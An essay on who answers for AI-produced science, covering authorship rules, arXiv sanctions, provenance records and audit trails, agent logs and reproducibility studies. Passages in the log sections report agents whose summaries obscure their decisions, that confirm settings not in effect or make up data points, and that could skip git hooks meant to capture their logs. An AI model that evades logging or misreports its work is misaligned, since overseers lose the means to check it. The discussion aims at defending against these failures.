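# Accountability in automated science without individual human sign-off

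## What an author's signature does and why it is under strain

Accountability in science means that someone answers for what a published paper claims. In modern journals, authors sign off on a paper by putting their names on it, and in doing so declare that they answer for its results. This custom rests on a long-unstated assumption that a person did the work, or was at least close enough to it to know what happened.

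Automated science, in which AI systems do most of the hypothesising, analysis, experimentation or writing, weakens that assumption. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea back to Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its estimates. Newer systems also write the paper. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) describes software pipelines that can read several hundred studies on diet and diabetes, combine the results statistically and produce a correctly formatted manuscript within hours. People still have to check the output. Reviewers were already scarce when *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,000 new papers in a single month at arXiv, the main repository for physics,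 mathematics and computing.

The alternatives to sign-off place accountability in processes or institutions. They include records of how a result was produced, reruns of analyses, repeat studies on new data, machine-checked proofs, payments for finding errors, and liability or insurance for AI developers. Whether any of these can replace the person who signs depends on what that person was doing.

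### The present rule

One of the standard definitions of an author comes from medicine. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their interpretation, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

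Under that last condition, an author promises that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the paper will be properly investigated and answered, not that the paper is right. Each author should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions, but the committee does not expect every author to have done everything.

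A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could arguably meet the conditions about contributing and drafting. But it cannot meet the condition on accountability, so the ICMJE excluded AI tools from authorship in 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, agrees that AI tools cannot be authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a submitted work and, not being legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Authors must disclose their use of such tools, and Oklahoma State University Library's *publisher policies* quotes COPE as saying that authors remain fully responsible even for the parts an AI tool produced.

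Because a machine cannot take responsibility for a paper, that responsibility goes to the remaining human authors. Lu and colleagues accept the reasoning about machines but object that the person who ran the pipeline now answers for output they may never have directed or verified.

The philosopher Neil Levy objects to the rule on different grounds. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), he takes COPE to mean answerability, roughly the capacity to give reasons for a claim when asked. He grants that AI systems lack this capacity but denies that authorship requires it. Papers with hundreds of authors make his view more plausible, since hardly any of those authors could answer for the whole paper. But even if Levy is right about the word "author", somebody still has to do the things that readers rely on authors to do.

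### Five jobs in one signature

An author who signs a paper takes on five responsibilities: vouching for the result, explaining it on request, correcting it, bearing sanctions, and compensating harm. A hypothetical example of an ordinary paper shows how they differ.

A surgeon designs a study of 1,200 patients after hip operations, a physiotherapist collects the records and a statistician writes the analysis code. The main result they report is that the 600 patients who walked on the day of the operation went home 1.5 days earlier on average than the 600 who walked later, after 3.1 days rather than 4.6.

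Authors vouch for a paper's results by signing it, and most readers never need more than that. For example, a hospital manager who reads an abstract cannot check the statistics, but she has some reason to rely on the reported result because three people with reputations to lose have put their names to it.

Then another team writes to ask how the authors treated patients who moved to the hospital's rehabilitation ward. The statistician opens her code to explain and finds that it counted these patients as having gone home, though each stayed three more days. There were 200 of them among the early walkers and 40 among the others, so the average stays rise by 1.0 and 0.2 days, to 4.1 and 4.8. The saving shrinks from 1.5 days to 0.7, and the authors send the journal a correction. Explaining a result often leads to correcting it, and it did here because someone who understood the code was still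 there to receive the letter.

An honest mistake of this kind causes the statistician some embarrassment. If she had invented the records, she would face sanctions, which can be heavy. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, has reported that the US Office of Research Integrity debarred a former Rice University scientist for 15 years. The threat of sanctions also gives authors a reason to check their work before they publish.

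Compensation is the weakest of the five, even among humans. Suppose the manager hired weekend physiotherapists because of the 1.5-day figure. The hospital has lost money, but without any injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and tort law often leaves the victim to bear it. Funders are better placed to recover their money. Retraction Watch also reported that a court ordered a historian to repay grant money over plagiarism in his books.

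An AI system is better suited to some of the jobs an author's signature does than to others. It can re-run its analysis and answer questions about it at any hour, possibly for longer than a human statistician would. But it has no career or money of its own to lose, so it can't be penalized as a human author can. Replacing the signature therefore means working out what would take its place in each job.

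### arXiv raises the price of signing

In May 2026 arXiv instead gave the signature more weight. The repository hosts preprints, which usually have not yet been peer reviewed. Volunteer moderators screen them but do not review them. Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in a series of posts on X. He began with the code of conduct, under which each author takes full responsibility for a paper's entire contents, however they were generated.

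arXiv bans authors for one year when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Dietterich's examples are citations of works that do not exist and stray remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before its author can post it on arXiv, and Dietterich gave no end date for this requirement. According to ETV Bharat (2026), moderators flag a case, a section chair confirms the evidence, and authors may appeal.

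arXiv imposes the ban when a paper shows visible signs that its authors did not check it, not when the paper is wrong. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, pointed out in ScienceAlert (2026) that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for discredited theories or poor evidence. In an interview with Nature, Dietterich defended treating such signs as evidence of wider neglect, asking what else authors are not checking if they are not checking the simple things.

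That is a fair question about authors who get caught, but it offers much less reassurance about everyone else. Kovanovic suggests that AI systems could check reference lists, and they probably should. However, an author can use such a tool to remove the reference errors that would reveal an unread analysis, and still not read the analysis.

Kovanovic interprets the ban as applying to every listed author. Dietterich's posts did not say so outright, though "each author takes full responsibility" suggests it. Most of the anger was about banning every author. Kovanovic gives the example of a paper with dozens or hundreds of authors who trust each other's expertise, one of whom lets in a fake citation. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quoted the economist James Miller, who asked what an author should do about a citation in a language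 he cannot read, or on technical material that only his co-author understands. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what happens to someone whose name a stranger adds to a paper without permission.

The objection seems weaker for references than its popularity suggests. A co-author can check that a Hungarian paper exists without reading Hungarian, and a shared penalty gives co-authors a reason to question each other before submission. The objection is much stronger for the other things Dietterich held authors responsible for, which include errors and misleading content of any kind. The physiotherapist in the hip study could have looked up every citation in an afternoon, but she could not have found the mistake in the code. Unlike a rule that makes every author fully responsible for everything, the ICMJE rule allows for this by requiring her to know who is responsible for the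 code and to have grounds for trusting that person.

Enforcement is a separate problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, the companies that sell places on author lists. In the same article, Reese Richardson of Northwestern University cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others to show the scale of the task. The study found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and estimated that thousands of affected manuscripts would reach arXiv each year. Sanctions also use up the time of people who can check papers, because staff must judge every case and then hear the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, the risk of punishment may be too small to change anyone's behaviour.

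### Certifying the result apart from the person

Lu and colleagues would stop relying on the signature as evidence of quality. They argue that publication has always certified both that the knowledge is sound and that a qualified human made a contribution worth claiming. Nobody had to separate the two while humans wrote everything. They doubt that honest disclosure can repair the system, and cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 in which about 0.1% disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals had adopted mandatory disclosure policies.

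Their procedure has two layers. In the first, reviewers ask, as they do today, whether the method is sound, the data support the claims, the statistics are correct, and the paper cites the relevant literature. They reject papers that fail and treat those that pass as valid knowledge, regardless of who or what produced them. Polished prose and thorough citation become a minimum standard, since a pipeline can supply both.

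Reviewers then grade the contribution by asking whether the best available pipeline could have produced it from the problem and the literature at the time of submission. The psychology example in the paper runs as follows:

1. Category A is work within a pipeline's reach. A researcher trains a model linking social media use to depression on synthetic data, then tests it on a public dataset of 11,878 American adolescents.
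2. Category B needs human judgment at identifiable stages. The link looks weaker in some cultures, and a researcher recognises that stigma may stop adolescents there from reporting symptoms, a distortion that the standard statistical tests would miss.
3. Category C is work whose starting idea contradicts what the field believes and lies beyond current pipelines. The historical example is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which explained results that the behaviourists of the 1950s had set aside as error.

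To keep grades accurate, editorial boards would agree on sets of problems, the best pipelines would compete on them, and journals would publish the top outputs, with full methods, in dedicated slots. Reviewers could then compare a submission with what machines had produced. Papers that claim no human contribution would go into the same slots. A grade stays tied to its date, so later progress in AI does not demote old work. Anyone who disputes a Category C grade in a high-stakes case, such as a prize, can have the best pipeline run on the evidence that existed at submission and compare the output with the archived benchmark.

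Lu and colleagues tried the scheme on two constructed cases, both assumed to pass the quality layer. In the first, a pipeline reads 50 papers, picks a gap and carries out the study, and the paper receives an A. In the second, the authors say that their question came from an earlier workshop abstract. The grade then depends on how unobvious that question was, and doubtful cases at the upper boundary receive a C. The exercise shows that the grading rules are consistent, but it gives no evidence that reviewers would catch a false result, and the scheme relies on the quality layer for that. Reviewers of the hip paper would have answered yes to every question on the list, because the manuscript gave no indication of how the code treated the rehabilitation ward.

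The layer also needs just as many competent reviewers as journals need now, plus time for the grading. The authors say their design requires no new institutions, but they want an independent body to re-run the benchmark, perhaps every quarter, and that seems to be a new institution.

Of the five jobs, the framework covers little besides vouching. Lu and colleagues leave accountability with authorship and let it vary with involvement, from the idea-originator, who supplies the question and does not claim to have verified the execution, to the full author, who has verified everything. They argue that this gives researchers a reason to be honest, because disclosure limits their liability to what they contributed. This is fairer to researchers, but someone else has to be liable for the rest. For a fully automated paper in a dedicated slot, they name nobody who would answer the letter about the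 rehabilitation ward.

### Keeping responsibility with people and institutions

King expects AI systems to make science faster, cheaper and more reproducible, but warns that they could also automate error. He still keeps responsibility with people and institutions, in proportion to the control each has. A nominal approver, who signs without the means to judge, creates only an illusion of accountability.

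Together, these two ideas require more than current practice does. As systems take over more of the work, the individual researcher controls less of it, so that person's share of responsibility should shrink and somebody else's should grow. Applying this principle would require a record, made before publication, of who could have changed the outcome at each stage of a study.

Suppose the hip study had used an AI agent in place of the statistician. The hospital controlled the records, and the surgeon chose the question and approved the manuscript. The agent's developer shaped how it writes and tests code, and the university decided that nobody needed to read that code before submission. Such a map would assign the rehabilitation-ward mistake mostly to the university and the developer, but today's rules assign it to the surgeon, who closely resembles the nominal approver King warned about.

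Sanctions on institutions already have some precedent. According to Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, India's national ranking of universities is to mark down institutions with unusually many retractions. Developers are a harder case because they may never learn that the study took place. A map can also spread blame so thinly that no one has much reason to check anything. arXiv's flat rule avoids that danger, but it also punishes some people who could not have known.

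The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues still want people to be accountable, and King wants rigorous evaluation and complete provenance, a record of which data, code, tools and agents produced a result and in what order. They disagree about whether a result can be trusted when no accountable person understands it. That depends on how much a check can establish without relying on the author's word.

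### Reproducibility, robustness and replication

Researchers use three words for such checks, often loosely. The original hip study, with the mistake still in its code, shows why the differences matter.

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and analysis. A stranger who downloads the 1,200 records and runs the statistician's code gets 1.5 days, so the paper's result is reproduced along with its mistake. This establishes that the published figure came from this code and these records. A failure might have exposed a missing file or a number typed in by hand.

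Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. Another statistician writes her own code, counts days on the rehabilitation ward as days in hospital, and finds a saving of 0.7. She then adjusts for how fit the patients were before surgery, because fitter people both walk sooner and leave sooner. The saving falls to 0.3, so the original claim is not robust. The authors may reply, perhaps rightly, that her measure of fitness is poor. Deciding what counts as a reasonable analysis takes judgment, and software does not remove the need for it.

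Replication means testing the same claim on new data. For example, a team in another country might follow 1,500 new patients and find little or no saving. Replication can reveal problems that reanalysis can't, including faults in how the first hospital chose its patients or kept its records. But the result can still be ambiguous, because the original finding may have been wrong or the second country may send everyone home early anyway.

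If the physiotherapist had made up the records, the code would still return 1.5 days. Every alternative analysis would use the same fabricated records, and many might produce similar results. A study of new patients would probably expose the problem, but someone would have to recruit them, operate on them and wait for them to be discharged.

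## Provenance records and audit trails

Before repeating the hip analysis, an outside researcher needs to know that the records and code she downloaded are the ones behind the published figure, and who has handled them. The study's provenance record contains this information. An audit trail is a time-ordered log of actions, built so that people can detect later changes to it. King's idea of dividing responsibility according to control also depends on such records.

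### A shared vocabulary for what happened

Computer systems can exchange provenance records only if they describe events in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defined those terms in its PROV standard. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a book or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions.

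With these parts, a record can describe an activity that used one file and generated another, and identify a person who took part on her employer's behalf. It can also describe one thing as derived from another, which takes more judgment. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. W3C does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another.

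The companion guide, W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), follows a blogger, Betty, who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the provenance record and traces the chart back to figures grouped by region, and those figures to a government dataset. Derek, who works for Chart Generators Inc, grouped the figures and drew the chart. Betty can now see where an error might have been introduced and whom to contact about it.

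Derek could have been a program, because PROV counts running software as an agent. An AI system can therefore appear in the record even though journals keep it off the author list. But "responsibility" means much less in PROV than in the ICMJE's rules, since whoever writes the record assigns it, and the agent doesn't have to accept it or answer questions about the work. PROV's treatment of delegation is more useful, because an agent who delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A record of the hip study could state that an AI agent acted on behalf of the surgeon or the university, but somebody would still have to decide which is right.

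### Packaging a run

Research Object Crate, or RO-Crate, packages files with a description of them, since the description is little use to someone who doesn't have the files. In its simplest form, a crate is a folder with one metadata file at the top, readable by people and programs, that describes everything inside and how the items relate. eScience Lab's *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released* (2025) announced a version that also sets out how one crate can refer to another, so a paper's crate could point to a hospital's dataset without copying it.

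*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extended the RO-Crate format to individual runs of an analysis. The resulting format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, can record both the planned steps and the inputs, settings, outputs and times of what actually ran, so a reader can compare the two and spot a skipped step.

The format comes in three levels of detail:

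1. Process Run Crate covers programs that a person runs by hand, one after another. In the example from Leo and colleagues, a user extracts the first ten lines of a file and then sorts them. The record connects the two steps because the output of one is the input of the other.
2. Workflow Run Crate describes a predefined workflow as a single box, with its inputs and outputs but not its inner steps.
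3. Provenance Run Crate opens the box and adds every step, with its intermediate files and settings.

The same code can give different answers with different versions of a software library, so a useful package also fixes the computing environment. Researchers usually do this with a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. WfExS-backend, one of the six workflow systems that Leo and colleagues describe, accepts only software in publicly accessible containers. Before running a workflow, it gathers the workflow itself, the exact version of the engine, the containers and the inputs.

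A companion tool can rerun some analyses directly from a crate, and Leo and colleagues used it to rerun a workflow that annotates pathology images. The tool works only for workflows written in one language, and the researchers warn that a full rerun may not always be possible.

### From a sensor to a published figure

Suppose the hip patients had worn motion sensors, so nobody had to write down when each first walked. A provenance record of the study might then have four entries.

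| Entry | What happened | What it used | What it produced | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download, 3 March | 1,200 sensors, with serial numbers and software version | File of walking times | Physiotherapist |
| 2 | Export, 4 March | The hospital's patient database | File of hospital stays | Hospital records office |
| 3 | Analysis, 9 March | Both files, the analysis code and its container | Average stays of 3.1 and 4.6 days | Statistician |
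| 4 | Drawing, 10 March | The averages and the plotting code | The published bar chart | Statistician |

The recording software computes a cryptographic hash for every file, a short fingerprint that depends on every character in the file. A widely used function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If someone alters a single discharge date, the new fingerprint looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint.

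Each entry contains the fingerprints of its own files and also the fingerprint of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and + joins pieces of text end to end, the fingerprint of the third entry is:

h₃ = H(h₂ + fingerprints of the inputs, code and container + fingerprint of the averages + name + date)

In June the letter about the rehabilitation ward arrives. Instead of owning up, the statistician deletes the ward transfers from the file of hospital stays, so that 240 patients seem to have gone straight home. Her code still returns 3.1 and 4.6 days, so a rerun doesn't reveal the deletion. But the file no longer matches its fingerprint in entry 2. If she edits entry 2 to fit, h₂ changes, and entry 3 still contains the old value. She then has to rewrite entries 3 and 4 as well, but this takes only a few seconds on a laptop, so a chain of hashes gives little protection while one person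 holds all of it.

The records office digitally signs the fingerprint of entry 2 with a private key that only the office holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The statistician can rewrite the entry, but she cannot sign the new version as the records office.

The whole group might agree to the cover-up, so a careful journal would also ask for a trusted timestamp. On 10 March the team sends h₄, without the data, to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs both together with h₄, and returns the result as a certificate. If the team rewrites the chain in June, h₄ will change, and an honest service won't issue a certificate with a March date for the new value.

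A stranger can now use a computer to recompute every fingerprint, check the signatures and the certificate, and confirm that each step's inputs came from an earlier step or a named outside source. She can then rerun the analysis in its container and compare the averages. She can do all this without trusting the authors, but she does have to trust the timestamping service and whoever vouches that the public keys belong to the people named.

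The original hip study would pass every one of these tests, because the record faithfully preserves the code along with its mistake.

The timestamp certificate proves that the record existed by 10 March, but not that it was the only one. The team could have timestamped twenty analyses that day and published the one they liked best. To rule that out, they would have to commit to an analysis before seeing the data, or use a system that logs every run and doesn't let them withhold any.

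### Rules that keep a signature beside the log

Regulated laboratories have kept detailed records for decades, and their regulators still want people to sign. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978, after inspectors found serious failings, including false data, in animal safety studies. Each study has a study director, a scientist who has overall responsibility for its conduct, interpretation and reporting and signs the final report. A quality assurance unit, separate from the study's staff, inspects the work in progress, checks that the report agrees with the raw data, and adds a signed statement listing the dates of its inspections.

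In the hip study, a quality unit would have compared the code with the protocol. If the protocol's definition of hospital days had included days on the rehabilitation ward, the unit would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. If the protocol had contained only the phrase "time until the patient goes home", the unit might well have missed it.

The FDA extended this approach to computers in 1997 with 21 CFR Part 11, its regulation on electronic records and signatures. Firms must keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, change or delete a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. When a technician corrects a mouse's weight from 42 to 24 grams, both numbers remain. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Journals could usefully require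 the same statement of meaning, since an author's name on a paper currently has to cover authorship, review and approval at once.

The American nuclear quality standard, NQA-1, requires someone other than the originator to verify software. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe trying to apply this rule at Idaho National Laboratory to simulation code that AI agents had helped write. The plan that governs their software requires an independent human reviewer, and they rule that an AI reviewer cannot fill the role. They also treat the person who directs an agent as the author of the contribution, however much of the code the agent produced.

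This rule works better here than the similar rule at journals because it settles who the originator is, although it may seem just as unfair to people who can't follow what the machine did. Without it, a laboratory could name one agent as originator and another as verifier, even if both ran on the same model and made the same mistakes. The author also shares responsibility with the independent reviewer, who decides whether the work goes in.

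All these arrangements depend on a limited number of studies, paid staff with time to inspect them, and an authority that can refuse the result. Academic science mostly lacks such staff and authorities, and automation removes the limit on the number of studies.

### The complete log of an AI experiment

Conventional laboratory records contain actions and outputs but not the reasons for them. AI agents could change that, because they coordinate in writing and software can keep all of it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of agents that measured films of nanoparticles with X-rays over three sessions and more than 50 active hours. A lead agent delegated work to others that operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose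 where to measure next. The team kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents themselves.

An AI system then linked each idea in the transcripts to the decision about it, the resulting code change and the finding that followed. Among ideas settled in a later message, the lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions and the scientist 31–38%. The scientist's share rose to 51–55% among decisions made by a participant who had not proposed the idea. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant.

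This is close to the map of control that King's principle requires. A university could use it to argue that the scientist had a real say in the experiment and didn't just nominally approve it. That would be hard to tell from the volume of text alone.

The auditing system ran on a model from Anthropic, which also makes the software behind the agents, so Luthra and colleagues asked human annotators and two OpenAI models to check samples of its work. The OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the reconstructed chains and the human annotators 62–86%, on a strict test in which every link had to be correct. The team reasonably bases its findings on overall shares rather than single cases. But accountability requires judging single cases, and the fact that such audits are mostly right does not establish that a particular researcher was responsible for an error.

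The transcripts also contained an unintentional false statement. In the third session, the scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist later noticed on a plot that the measured points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and corrected the fault in the code. An auditor with only the messages would have read that the setting was in place, because the contrary evidence came from the instrument's positions.

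One large advantage of complete logs is that software can compare them with the finished paper. According to Luthra and colleagues, Kim and others found that most papers that advanced agents wrote on open research problems reported results that did not trace back to the logs. A reviewer with only the manuscript is unlikely to notice this.

### Who writes the log

Raw logs are long and tedious, so Bhave and colleagues had the agent summarise them. They found that the summaries abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making "in notable ways". They suggest giving the agent further instructions to preserve the important decisions, but this seems a weak remedy, since they also saw agents neglect written instructions during long sessions.

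Their other proposal is better. A small program called a hook can automatically copy in the raw session log whenever a developer submits work to the shared code repository, even if the agent doesn't. But the agent may be able to bypass the hook. Git, the version-control program they use, has an option that skips such hooks, and a coding agent with command-line access could use it. A check on the server that receives the work is safer because the agent doesn't control that machine.

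Other entries in the log should also be checked against independent records. If an agent reports that it ran a measurement at noon, the instrument should have its own record of it. The company that hosts the model could keep fingerprints of the messages it processes. An agent or a researcher who wanted to falsify the history would then have to falsify several records, some of them held by other people. This matters even more if the logs may serve as evidence in court.

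### A public name for an AI author

A project's log can identify an agent by any label the software gives it, but that label is meaningless outside the project. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a permanent public identifier for AI systems that write papers, modelled on ORCID, the register that gives human researchers a 16-digit number. To register a system, its operator would have to log in with a valid ORCID. The public entry would list the model and version, the operator and the date of creation. An editor who found invented data in a paper could then look up the person who deployed the system.

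In an earlier project by the team behind AICID, an AI identity published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and was invited to review for a journal, which shows the need for such a system. AICID is still an early prototype, and its adoption by publishers is only a proposal.

Vidal and Monperrus seem too hopeful in arguing that machine-readable identifiers would make disclosure enforceable without relying on authors' goodwill. A submission system can read an identifier only if the operator supplies one, and one use they suggest is rejecting manuscripts that carry it. An operator who expects rejection has good reason to put a human name on the paper and not disclose the use of AI. Given how few authors disclose AI use under today's rules, many operators may do this.

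The operator also decides whether a new model needs a new identifier. One AICID may therefore cover several different systems over the years, and readers could infer little about the current model from a good record under an old one. The register identifies a person to hold responsible for an error, but it does not establish that this person could have prevented it.

### Intact records of wrong results

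In the Idaho project, an agent produced a bad result even though the logs and version history were in order. The team had asked it to implement a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, escapes from an irradiated ceramic. The agent left out a term for damage that disappears as the material heats up, because the source paper also omitted it, so the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Bhave and colleagues report that human review and extensive testing exposed the error and that automated checks alone did not.

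In a second case, the team asked an agent to read data points off a published graph. The agent left out some points and made others up, without expressing any doubt, and someone had to redo the work by hand. If the team had hashed, signed and timestamped the agent's numbers, the record would have passed every later check despite these errors.

Hardware can protect data slightly earlier in the process. A motion sensor could sign its own readings, so that the physiotherapist can't edit them after the download. She could still produce false readings by strapping the sensor to her own ankle and walking around the ward, because a signature protects data only once it has been recorded.

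### Cost, uptake and readers

Recording provenance takes little computing power. Leo and colleagues cite earlier work in which COMPSs, a system for supercomputers, captured provenance without slowing the computation significantly. Storage is a bigger burden, since Bhave and colleagues found that raw agent logs pile up quickly. They suggest keeping recent logs whole and compressing or simplifying older ones. That saves space, but a simplified log is less useful to someone who questions a result five years later, and it no longer matches the original's fingerprint.

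The larger burden is the time people must spend on these records, and it has held back earlier formats. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* attributes low adoption and growing frustration to tools that required researchers to master metadata schemes or complex software. CWLProv, a detailed forerunner of Workflow Run RO-Crate, had only one implementation when Leo and colleagues wrote, so they kept the number of required items in their own format small. Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, describes similar trouble in neuroscience, where adoption of shared data standards is inconsistent even though public repositories promote them, because researchers get little reward for the effort and often have no support.

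RO-Crate has been more widely adopted than most such formats. Its developers' own page, eScience Lab's *Research Objects Crate (RO-Crate)*, lists uses ranging from a workflow registry to a study of vaccine effectiveness. The list shows that people create crates, but evidence that anyone opens them afterwards is much harder to find.

Automated AI research may produce logs much faster than a person can read them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, about one every 2.3 hours. It used 11.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or 114 million per paper. Much of that was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but if even 1% belonged in a log, each paper's log would be roughly 850,000 words long and take a person about 57 hours to read.

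Drug regulators tie the review of audit trails to a decision. In 2018 guidance for manufacturers, the FDA recommends that staff review changes to critical data before they approve a record, and its inspectors can ask to see the trail. Science could do something similar. Software would compare the numbers in every paper with its log, which might catch many failures of the kind Kim and others found, and people would read a few randomly chosen logs in full. Authors would have some reason to keep all their logs accurate because they couldn't predict which ones would be read.

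However, somebody would need the right to open the records. For the X-ray experiments, Luthra and colleagues have published the audit's definitions and prompts, some of the X-ray images and a sanitised excerpt from one session. The full audit data is available only on request, subject to the facility's security policy.

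## Re-running published analyses

An outside analyst who has the hip study's data and code can check whether they reproduce the 1.5-day result. This often takes far longer than the afternoon one might expect.

She first gets the files, which may mean persuading the hospital to let her see patient records. Then she rebuilds the computing environment. A container makes this quick, but without one she has to guess which version of each library the statistician had installed in March. She runs the scripts in the right order, fixes any that refer to a folder on the statistician's laptop, and compares each output with the number in the paper. To test robustness as well, she changes choices that another competent analyst might have made differently. For instance, she might leave out patients who died in hospital, or compare medians, because a few very long stays can raise an average.

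Re-running a published analysis can take weeks, even for people who know the material well. Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015), in *Better reporting for better research*, recount that Phil Bourne set out in 2013 to reproduce a computational biology paper from his own laboratory. It took 280 hours, or seven working weeks.

### Deciding what counts as a match

If a paper reports 1.5 days and the analyst also gets 1.5, the result matches. A result of 1.4 is harder to interpret, because a newer library or a random step in the analysis can shift a number slightly without anyone having made a mistake. Every large reproduction project therefore has to decide how large a difference still counts as a match, and different projects set different limits.

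Reproducibility projects don't always measure the same thing. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* covers 49 papers on such projects, only 23 of which clearly defined "reproducibility". In 27 of the 49, researchers had applied the same analysis to different data, which this report calls replication. Comparing "reproducibility rates" from two projects therefore requires first checking that both teams measured the same thing.

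Miske, Gay and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearer definitions of reproducibility in *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*. They counted a result as precisely reproduced if the numbers were the same, and as approximately reproduced if the new effect was within 15% of the original or the new P value was within 0.05 of the original. (A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) For the hip study, any saving from about 1.3 to 1.7 days would count as an approximate reproduction.

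The margin for P values is generous. A claim with a published P value of 0.04 would still pass if the re-run gave 0.08, although only the first is statistically significant by the usual convention. Publishing the size of every discrepancy would be better, because readers could then apply their own standard.

### What happened to 600 papers

Miske and colleagues worked within Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. SCORE aimed to find accurate ways of judging the credibility of research on a large scale. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018.

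For the reproducibility study the team examined 600 papers, and most of them failed at the first step. Data were available for 24%, and WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* gives the share with both data and code as 20%. The researchers attempted to reproduce 143 papers, with these results:

| What the analysts had to work with | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
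|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Public sources, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

The 74% comes to about 106 papers, fewer than one in five of the original 600. For most of the rest, nobody could tell whether the published numbers followed from the data.

Sharing may make papers reproducible, but the table doesn't prove it. Careful authors are probably more willing to share, so some of the gap may reflect their care. WesternU describes the causal question as open, and also warns against treating a failed reproduction as proof that a finding is wrong. The original authors may have described their steps badly, or the person repeating them may have made a mistake.

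Data are becoming more available. Among the journals in the sample, the share that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. Sharing should be easier still in automated science, because a pipeline can't run unless its data and code are in a form that a machine can use. The developers could package both with every paper with little extra work, though they still couldn't release hospital records and other data that privacy law keeps closed.

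### Five analysts, one dataset

The SCORE robustness study tested what happens when competent people get the same data and choose how to analyse it. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, chose 100 studies and one claim from each. They gave each claim and the original data to at least five analysts, who worked independently and each reported one main result. A total of 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

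To compare results in different units, the team converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It counted two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within that margin, and 57% matched within 0.2.

Analysts reproduced the original conclusions more often than the original numbers. They reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. But only 34 of the 100 claims were supported by all of their reanalyses, while 80 were supported by a majority.

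Two analyses can also reach the same conclusion but differ widely in the size of the effect. Suppose the length of stay after a hip operation has a standard deviation of 2 days. The original saving of 1.5 days is then a Cohen's d of 0.75. The saving of 0.3 days, found after the second statistician fixed the code and adjusted for fitness, is a d of 0.15, which is far from the original even by the wider margin. With 1,200 patients, the smaller saving would probably still be statistically significant, so she could truthfully report the same conclusion, that early walkers go home sooner. But the hospital manager deciding whether to hire weekend physiotherapists needs to know that the benefit is four fifths smaller.

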